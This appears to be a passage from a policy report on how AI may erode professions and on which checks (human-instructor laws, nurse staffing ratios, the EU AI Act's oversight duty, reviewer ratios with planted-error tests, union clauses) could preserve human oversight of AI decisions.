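Hong and colleagues expect AI to reach the standard on more tasks as it improves, and in some areas it is improving quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win a difficult strategy game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic level. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI but notes that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick finds these weaknesses harder to describe than the simple errors and made-up facts of earlier models. They may also be harder for a busy reviewer to catch.

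AI can reduce the number of jobs before it can do any whole job properly. Suppose ten analysts each take eight hours to write a report. An AI system's drafts are never good enough to publish, so it fails the employee standard, but an analyst can check and correct a draft in four hours. Five analysts can then produce as many reports as ten did. Unless the firm wants more reports, it can leave the next five vacancies unfilled.

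Universities did something similar when they divided up the professor's job. An adjunct could replace a professor in the classroom without doing research or sitting on committees. Concern about quality slowed this down only if someone responsible for the whole job noticed the missing parts. Epoch deliberately compares AI with a good employee. A department that has lost its graders may instead compare it with having nobody to mark the essays, which is a much lower standard.

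### What one sector's history can support

The university record is good evidence that separate budget decisions can weaken a protected profession, with little feedback and in ways that are hard to reverse, even if few of the people involved want that result. Universities were slow to notice and correct the change, which is a reason to doubt that other institutions would surely do so.

The university case can't show how likely AI is to cause the same kind of displacement. University teaching is a natural example to study because casualization happened there. Suppose 100 professions faced similar pressure to cut costs. The history of universities would look the same whether 5 or 95 of those professions had lost most of their permanent jobs. To estimate the probability, researchers would have to choose a set of professions without knowing how each turned out, then count how many kept their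 permanent staff.

The record is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. The tenured and tenure-track share of university faculty fell by about 21 percentage points over 36 years, but that depended on how fast professors retired, what adjuncts cost and what work adjuncts could do. AI changes all of these, and it can take over work that adjuncts would have done. There is also no agreed way to measure the outcome. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, even for military AI alone. The change in universities could be measured by counting teaching posts, but with AI, a count of jobs would miss people who keep their posts and no longer make the decisions.

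## Which checks could work for AI?

A check on AI has to cover more than headcount, and the record of universities' own checks suggests five tests:

1. Does the check count the total? At ten elite universities, department chairs knew about their own hires but not about other departments'.
2. Does it act before the decision? Many accreditors reviewed a college only once in ten years.
3. Does it control money? California State University's senate got a report on the decline of tenure but could not make campuses pay for its recommendations.
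4. Does it carry a penalty? California's community college districts could miss the 75% goal for decades at no cost.
5. Does it protect the function and not only the person? Tenure protected professors from dismissal, but nobody had to replace them when they retired.

| Check | Counts the total? | Acts before the decision? | Controls money? | Has a penalty? | Protects the function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
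| Law requiring a human instructor | No | Yes | No | None in the text | No |
| Nurse-to-patient ratio | Yes, on each unit | Yes | No | Fines | Partly |
| EU duty of human oversight | No | Partly | No | Fines | Partly |
| Central approval for cutting reviewers | If someone keeps a tally | Yes | Yes | The office can refuse | If it has to assess the work |
| Charge on the unit that cuts | No | Yes | Yes | The charge itself | No |
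| Public count of jobs lost to AI | Yes, if employers answer honestly | No | No | Mostly embarrassment | No |
| AI clause in a union contract | Only for jobs it covers | Yes, if it requires notice | No | Arbitration | Sometimes |

### Laws that require a human instructor

California has passed three laws that reserve academic jobs for people. Under AB 2370 (2024), the instructor of record for a community college course, who is formally responsible for it, "shall be a person" with the usual qualifications. California Legislature's *SB-241 Community colleges* (2025) extends the requirement to librarians, counsellors, administrators and several other jobs. On August 27, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a similar law for California State University (GovBuddy, *SB 928*, 2026). It covers professors, lecturers, librarians, counsellors and coaches, including part-time and temporary ones.

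The laws closed a gap in the community colleges' qualification rules. These had never specified that an instructor must be human, according to the Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *AB 2370 (Cervantes)* (2024), an analysis by legislative staff. Lawmakers were also reacting to events at Boston University. The committee's *SB 241 (Cervantes)* (2025) describes a 2024 memo there that authorised professors to use AI in place of striking graduate teaching assistants.

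AB 2370 was much stronger when it was introduced in February 2024. It would have barred colleges from using AI "to replace faculty" in teaching students and interacting with them regularly, and allowed AI only as a "peripheral tool" for tasks such as assessment and tutoring. An amendment that April, shown in California Legislature's *CA AB2370* (2024), replaced this ban with the sentence about the instructor of record, which only determines who is named as the course's instructor and doesn't protect the work of teaching.

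Suppose a college has 1,500 students taking introductory psychology, and each full-time teacher normally has five classes of 30. The college needs ten teachers. It could instead name one qualified person as instructor of record for all 1,500 and have AI do the teaching and grading. In a 40-hour week, that person would have 1.6 minutes for each student, compared with 16 minutes for a teacher with five classes. The wording of the three laws doesn't clearly forbid this, because none of them limits the number of students per instructor. Other rules might, such as the federal student-aid requirement that online courses include regular and substantive interaction with an instructor.

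The laws also leave colleges free to use AI for grading and tutoring. *AB 2370 and the Future of AI in Community College Education* (Balch, 2025), though published in the journal of the faculty association that sponsored the bill, notes that AB 2370 mentions neither. The omission was deliberate, since *Cervantes Bill to Protect Community College Faculty from Encroachment by Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Assemblymember Sabrina Cervantes), a press release from the bill's author, lists course development, grading and tutoring as permitted uses. The two later laws explicitly allow staff to use AI tools to provide services to students.

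That exception matters most for counsellors. The president of the same faculty association told Inside Higher Ed that some AI tools in California were starting to replace them. Under SB 241, a college can't give a chatbot the title of counsellor, but it can let a chatbot answer the questions students used to take to counsellors, and then leave the position empty when a counsellor retires.

Illinois tried to protect more of the teaching itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201* bars community college courses from using AI "as the sole source of instruction" in place of a faculty member. But one human lecture a term might satisfy that. A Republican legislator who opposed the bill called it too vague to work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says*, and other critics said it would hold back innovation.

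California's AB 2370 passed with no votes against it, and the Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928 (Cervantes)* (2026) lists no registered opponents. There may have been little opposition because the laws don't require colleges to hire anyone or spend anything. In May 2026, while SB 928 was before the legislature, California State University extended its ChatGPT contract for three years at $13 million a year. The new law doesn't affect that contract.

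The laws require a human to be responsible for each course at a public college, which could become more important as AI improves. This gives students someone to complain to, but it would not stop a college from replacing nine of its ten psychology teachers.

### Nurse-to-patient ratios

Hospitals offer a better-tested model. California passed a law in 1999 requiring minimum nurse-to-patient ratios, and general hospitals have had to meet them since 2004. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) compared hospitals that had been below the standard with hospitals that already met it. The law increased staffing in the first group. *Study* (Becker's ASC Review) reports that hospitals kept relying on highly skilled nurses and added about half an hour of nursing per patient per day, although many people had expected them to comply by hiring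 less skilled nurses.

The benefit to patients is less clear. Cook and colleagues found that patients' results did not improve more at the hospitals that had to add nurses than at other hospitals. Healthforce Center at UCSF's *Assessing the Impact of California's Nurse Staffing Ratios on Hospitals* likewise found no clear effect on the quality measures associated with nursing. It also found no link between the ratios and the fall in hospitals' operating margins after 2004, so the ratios may have been easier to afford than hospitals had feared. Nurses seem to have benefited. Infection Control Today's *Higher Nurse-to-Patient Standard Improves Staff Safety* (2014) reports research linking the law to a large fall in their work injuries.

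The results from Queensland, Australia, were much better for patients. In 2016 the state limited the average number of patients per nurse to four in selected hospitals. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients, before the change and two years after it.

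| Change from 2016 to 2018 | Hospitals with ratios | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of death within 30 days | −11% | +7% (could be chance) |
| Odds of readmission within 7 days | No change | +6% |

Hospital stays got shorter in both groups, but more so in the hospitals with ratios. The researchers, several of whom worked at QUT, estimated that the policy prevented 145 deaths and 255 readmissions (QUT, 2021). Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about A$70 million, more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

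The state chose which hospitals had to comply, so other differences between the two groups could explain some of this. The state's health department also helped pay for the study. But McHugh and colleagues found that patients did better where staffing had improved more, as we would expect if the extra nurses were the cause. The California studies measured different outcomes in a different health system, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Together, they show that a ratio can reliably increase staffing, but they don't show that more staff will always produce better results.

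### Why a ratio binds more tightly than a goal

One hire hardly affects a distant goal like California's 75% for full-time teaching, but one admission can break a hospital's nurse ratio. If the limit is six patients per nurse, three nurses can look after 18 patients, and a 19th requires a fourth nurse. The required number of nurses rises automatically with the number of patients, and the nurses on the ward can see a breach. A lecturer has no such way of noticing that a district's full-time share has slipped from 60% to 59%.

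California has also made breaches more expensive. From 2020, a general hospital had to pay $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one, but several violations found in one inspection counted as one, according to the California Department of Public Health's *AFL 20-04*. Since January 1, 2026, each day has counted separately, according to the department's *AFL 26-04* (2026). A hospital found to have been short of nurses for seven days could once have been fined $15,000, but would now be fined $195,000.

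A hospital can avoid the fine only if it could not have predicted the shortage, acted promptly, and tried every nurse on its on-call list. The state now specifies who can be on that list, so calling nurses who were not scheduled to be available doesn't count.

South Korea's nurse staffing law shows that a legal minimum isn't enough by itself. *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality* reports that about a third of the hospitals it studied did not comply with the law. Korea also gave hospitals more revenue and recommended that they spend it on nurses' working conditions. *Effect of Nurses' Working Conditions Improvement Policy on Patient Outcomes* found no improvement for patients. It recommends making that spending compulsory, checking it and recovering misused money. California's community colleges had similar trouble with money for full-time posts.

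### Psychiatric hospitals in 2026

California's psychiatric hospitals are an example of a strict ratio introduced suddenly. The 1999 law covered them too, but the state wrote no ratios for them until 2026. Since June 1, they have needed one nurse for every six adult patients and one for every five patients under 18. *California Enacts Mandatory Nurse-to-Patient Staffing Ratios for Acute Psychiatric Hospitals* (Watkins and Stone, 2026) describes how the state closed several loopholes. Hospitals can't average the ratio over a shift, use a lower one at night, or count supervisors who have duties other than patient care. Under an earlier draft, one nurse could have been responsible for up to 24 patients in a 12-hour shift.

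Hospitals hired more than 1,000 nurses to prepare. They had also warned that more than 800 beds would close if the rule took effect in January, and the state delayed it. In the rule's early days, 65 beds were closing in four counties, about half of them for young people, according to *'Making a bad situation worse'* in Becker's Behavioral Health. That is far below 800, but it covers only the first closures, and the delay had given hospitals more time to recruit.

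The California Hospital Association's *New Staffing Ratios Force Bed Closures* (2026) argues that the state allowed too little time to train new nurses and ignored that sleeping patients need less care. The association puts the cost of compliance at over $145 million. The California Nurses Association sees the staffing rule as a safety measure that patients have waited 27 years for. Becker's Behavioral Health's *California's psych nurse ratio fallout prompts a new state inspection unit* reports that by August, state lawmakers were pressing regulators to loosen the rule.

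The ratio also affected jobs it didn't cover. In *Rebids, resignations and reshuffling*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, nurses said they were taking on other people's tasks as the number of counsellor and technician posts fell. A hospital that has to employ more nurses on the same budget may cut staff who don't count towards the ratio. An AI rule that protected only "reviewers" could similarly lead a company to cut the engineers who test the system or the staff who handle appeals.

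### A ratio for people who check AI

A company could apply the same idea to its AI. If a rule required one trained reviewer for every 200 claims a day, the earlier insurer, whose AI decides 1,200 claims a day, would need six reviewers. At 12 minutes per claim, they could properly check 240 claims a day, or a fifth of the total. If the business grew to 2,000 claims a day, it would need ten reviewers, so customers brought in by the sales department wouldn't leave the claims department with less time for each check.

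The rule would also have to require 12 minutes per claim, or the insurer could have six people approve all 1,200 claims at 2.4 minutes each. Even then, a reviewer could spend 12 minutes on a claim and still accept whatever the AI recommended.

To protect the function, the insurer would have to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. It could slip claims with known errors into their work and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test baggage screeners similarly, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags. If the reviewers found only 6 of 20 planted errors, the company would know that its oversight was weak, even though a person had signed every decision.

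### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include assessing what students have learned, so AI grading at a European university would probably count.

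These duties have produced no results yet because the EU has delayed their start, which was due in August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for uses such as education and recruitment. Some high-risk rules will not apply until 2028, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from Slovenia's regulator.

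Article 14 covers more of the function than California's laws do. It deals with skill and authority, two of the four parts of oversight capacity, and companies that break it face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. But it doesn't set a minimum number of overseers or a minimum time per decision. A university could train one lecturer, give her the power to overrule the AI, and send her 1,500 essays a week. A regulator might decide that this was not effective oversight, but would have to argue that without a numerical standard.

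Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks duties of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. They defer to bad advice, overrule good advice, and struggle to tell which is which. A legal requirement for oversight then makes a faulty system look safe enough to use. It also lets the agency and the supplier blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

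The experiments on automation bias, including the one with trained doctors, support the first part of his argument. The claim that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the rule.

Some researchers reply that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers need enough power over the system, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes that institutions check them too. These researchers concede much of Green's point, since simply requiring a person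 in the loop meets none of these conditions.

Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. The proposal does well on the second and fifth tests. It would take time and money, and an agency keen to buy a system may produce flattering evidence. It also requires people who can judge that evidence, so an agency that has already lost its experts could struggle to carry it out.

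### Approval from above

A department at Illinois State University has to ask permission to refill a post, but not to let the work lapse. An organisation could reverse this for people who check AI by automatically refilling a vacant reviewer's post unless a central office agrees to remove it.

Nuclear power stations in Britain already work under a rule like this. Condition 36 of their site licences requires operators to keep enough staff to run the site safely and to control any change in staffing that could affect safety. Operators have to assess such a change before they make it, and the regulator can require its approval for the most serious ones. A manager therefore has to consider what a post does for safety before cutting it to save money.

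Some companies have set up central approval to discourage hiring where AI could do the work. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told teams to show why AI could not do the work before they asked for more staff. Companies can evidently make managers justify staffing decisions one by one. A rule to protect oversight would instead make them justify doing without a person.

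Central approval suits organisations in which departments cut reviewers separately and nobody plans the total, because it lets someone see all the cuts together. It does little when senior managers want the cuts. Meta's executives planned its reductions in human review themselves, so requiring their approval would have changed nothing. In that case, only an outside rule or regulator could check them.

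### Charging for the shared cost

An organisation can also let departments decide but make them pay for the harm to others. In the earlier model, replacing a professor saved the department $86,000 and cost the institution $120,000, of which the department bore only $3,000. If the department were charged the remaining $117,000, it would lose $34,000 by replacing the professor, the same amount the institution loses. The proposed tax on automated jobs works the same way between firms.

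The charge has to be close to the true shared cost. If that cost were $60,000, replacing the professor would leave the institution $26,000 better off, but a $117,000 charge would still stop the department from doing it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this cost for professors, let alone for people who check AI.

Internal charges work better for things that an organisation can measure. In a Yale University trial, campus buildings that were charged for their carbon emissions used less energy than comparison buildings. Yale could measure those emissions using energy meters, but an organisation has no similar way to measure the objections that go unraised because a reviewer has gone.

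A simpler step would be to charge departments for AI, but that would remove only a small distortion. California State University's $13 million contract costs less than $30 a year for each of its roughly 460,000 students, so a department's share would be small compared with the $20,000 it might save by not hiring a grader. To change that hiring decision, the university would also have to charge departments for checking the AI's grades.

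### Counting jobs and bargaining over them

Governments have begun to ask employers how many jobs AI has replaced. Since March 2025, New York State's form for announcing mass layoffs has included a checkbox for whether automation was a reason. Almost a year later, Bloomberg had found no company that had ticked it. Employers have little reason to invite bad publicity, and many could honestly say that a layoff had several causes.

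The form also covers only layoffs, so it would miss the slowdown in junior hiring found at firms that adopted AI. A bill that Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in November 2025 would require large employers to report both layoffs and posts left unfilled because of AI. That would be much closer to the count needed, but it would still depend on a manager's opinion about why a job disappeared. It might be easier to verify how many decisions an organisation made each month, how many people checked them and for how long.

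Unions can act earlier if their contracts require notice. The union contract at Politico, an American news company, requires the company to give notice before introducing AI that would significantly affect members' jobs, and to maintain human oversight when it uses AI to gather news. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken these terms with two AI products. The ruling shows that an AI clause can be enforced, although one of the products had appeared more than a year earlier.

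Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have a stricter agreement. Their contract, ratified in February 2025, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment until 2030. Few professions could win such a ban, because few have as much leverage as workers who can close a country's ports. Adjuncts on one-term contracts have much less. An AI clause also doesn't help junior workers whom a company never hires.

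Bargaining lets rules fit each workplace. In their analysis of AB 2370, legislative staff asked whether colleges and unions should settle the role of AI locally, and whether the state should limit a tool that might help students. Local bargaining could cover class sizes and grading, which the state laws leave out. But protections would differ between colleges, and would probably be weakest where teachers have no union.

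### What the checks would cost

A floor can keep people in jobs that no longer need doing. American railways employed firemen to tend the boilers of steam locomotives. Unions kept many of these jobs on diesel locomotives, which needed no stoking. In 1963 an arbitration board let the railways phase out most of the jobs on freight trains. The unions had argued that a second person in the cab was a valuable lookout, so the dispute was partly about whether the fireman had become an overseer.

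The same could happen to the insurer's six reviewers. If the AI gets 5% of claims wrong, the 240 claims they check each day will include about 12 errors. If it improves to one error in a thousand claims, they will see about one every four days. Policyholders would then be paying most of the reviewers' salaries for very little benefit.

Floors can also slow real improvements. When AI diagnoses written cases better than doctors, a rule that lets doctors overrule it could lead to more wrong diagnoses. A new insurer with an excellent system would have to hire as many reviewers per claim as a rival with a poor one. Employers often make this kind of argument against staffing rules. Port operators, for example, said they needed new technology to move more cargo through limited space. They have an interest in saying so, just as unions have an interest in keeping jobs, but that doesn't show that either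 side is wrong.

Organisations can also meet any fixed number by relabelling staff or costs. California had to stop psychiatric hospitals from counting supervisors as bedside nurses, and its auditor found community colleges recording other costs as instructors' pay. A company that has to meet a reviewer ratio could call people reviewers even if they spend most of the day on other work. Tests with planted errors would make this harder, because someone who rarely reviews claims will probably miss the errors.

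The insurer could also use the results to decide when to lower the floor. If the AI made very few mistakes for a year, and reviewers caught nearly all the planted mistakes, the insurer might safely go from one reviewer per 200 claims to one per 400. The insurer would still need some experts who could decide claims without the AI, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the AI's error rate had gone up again.
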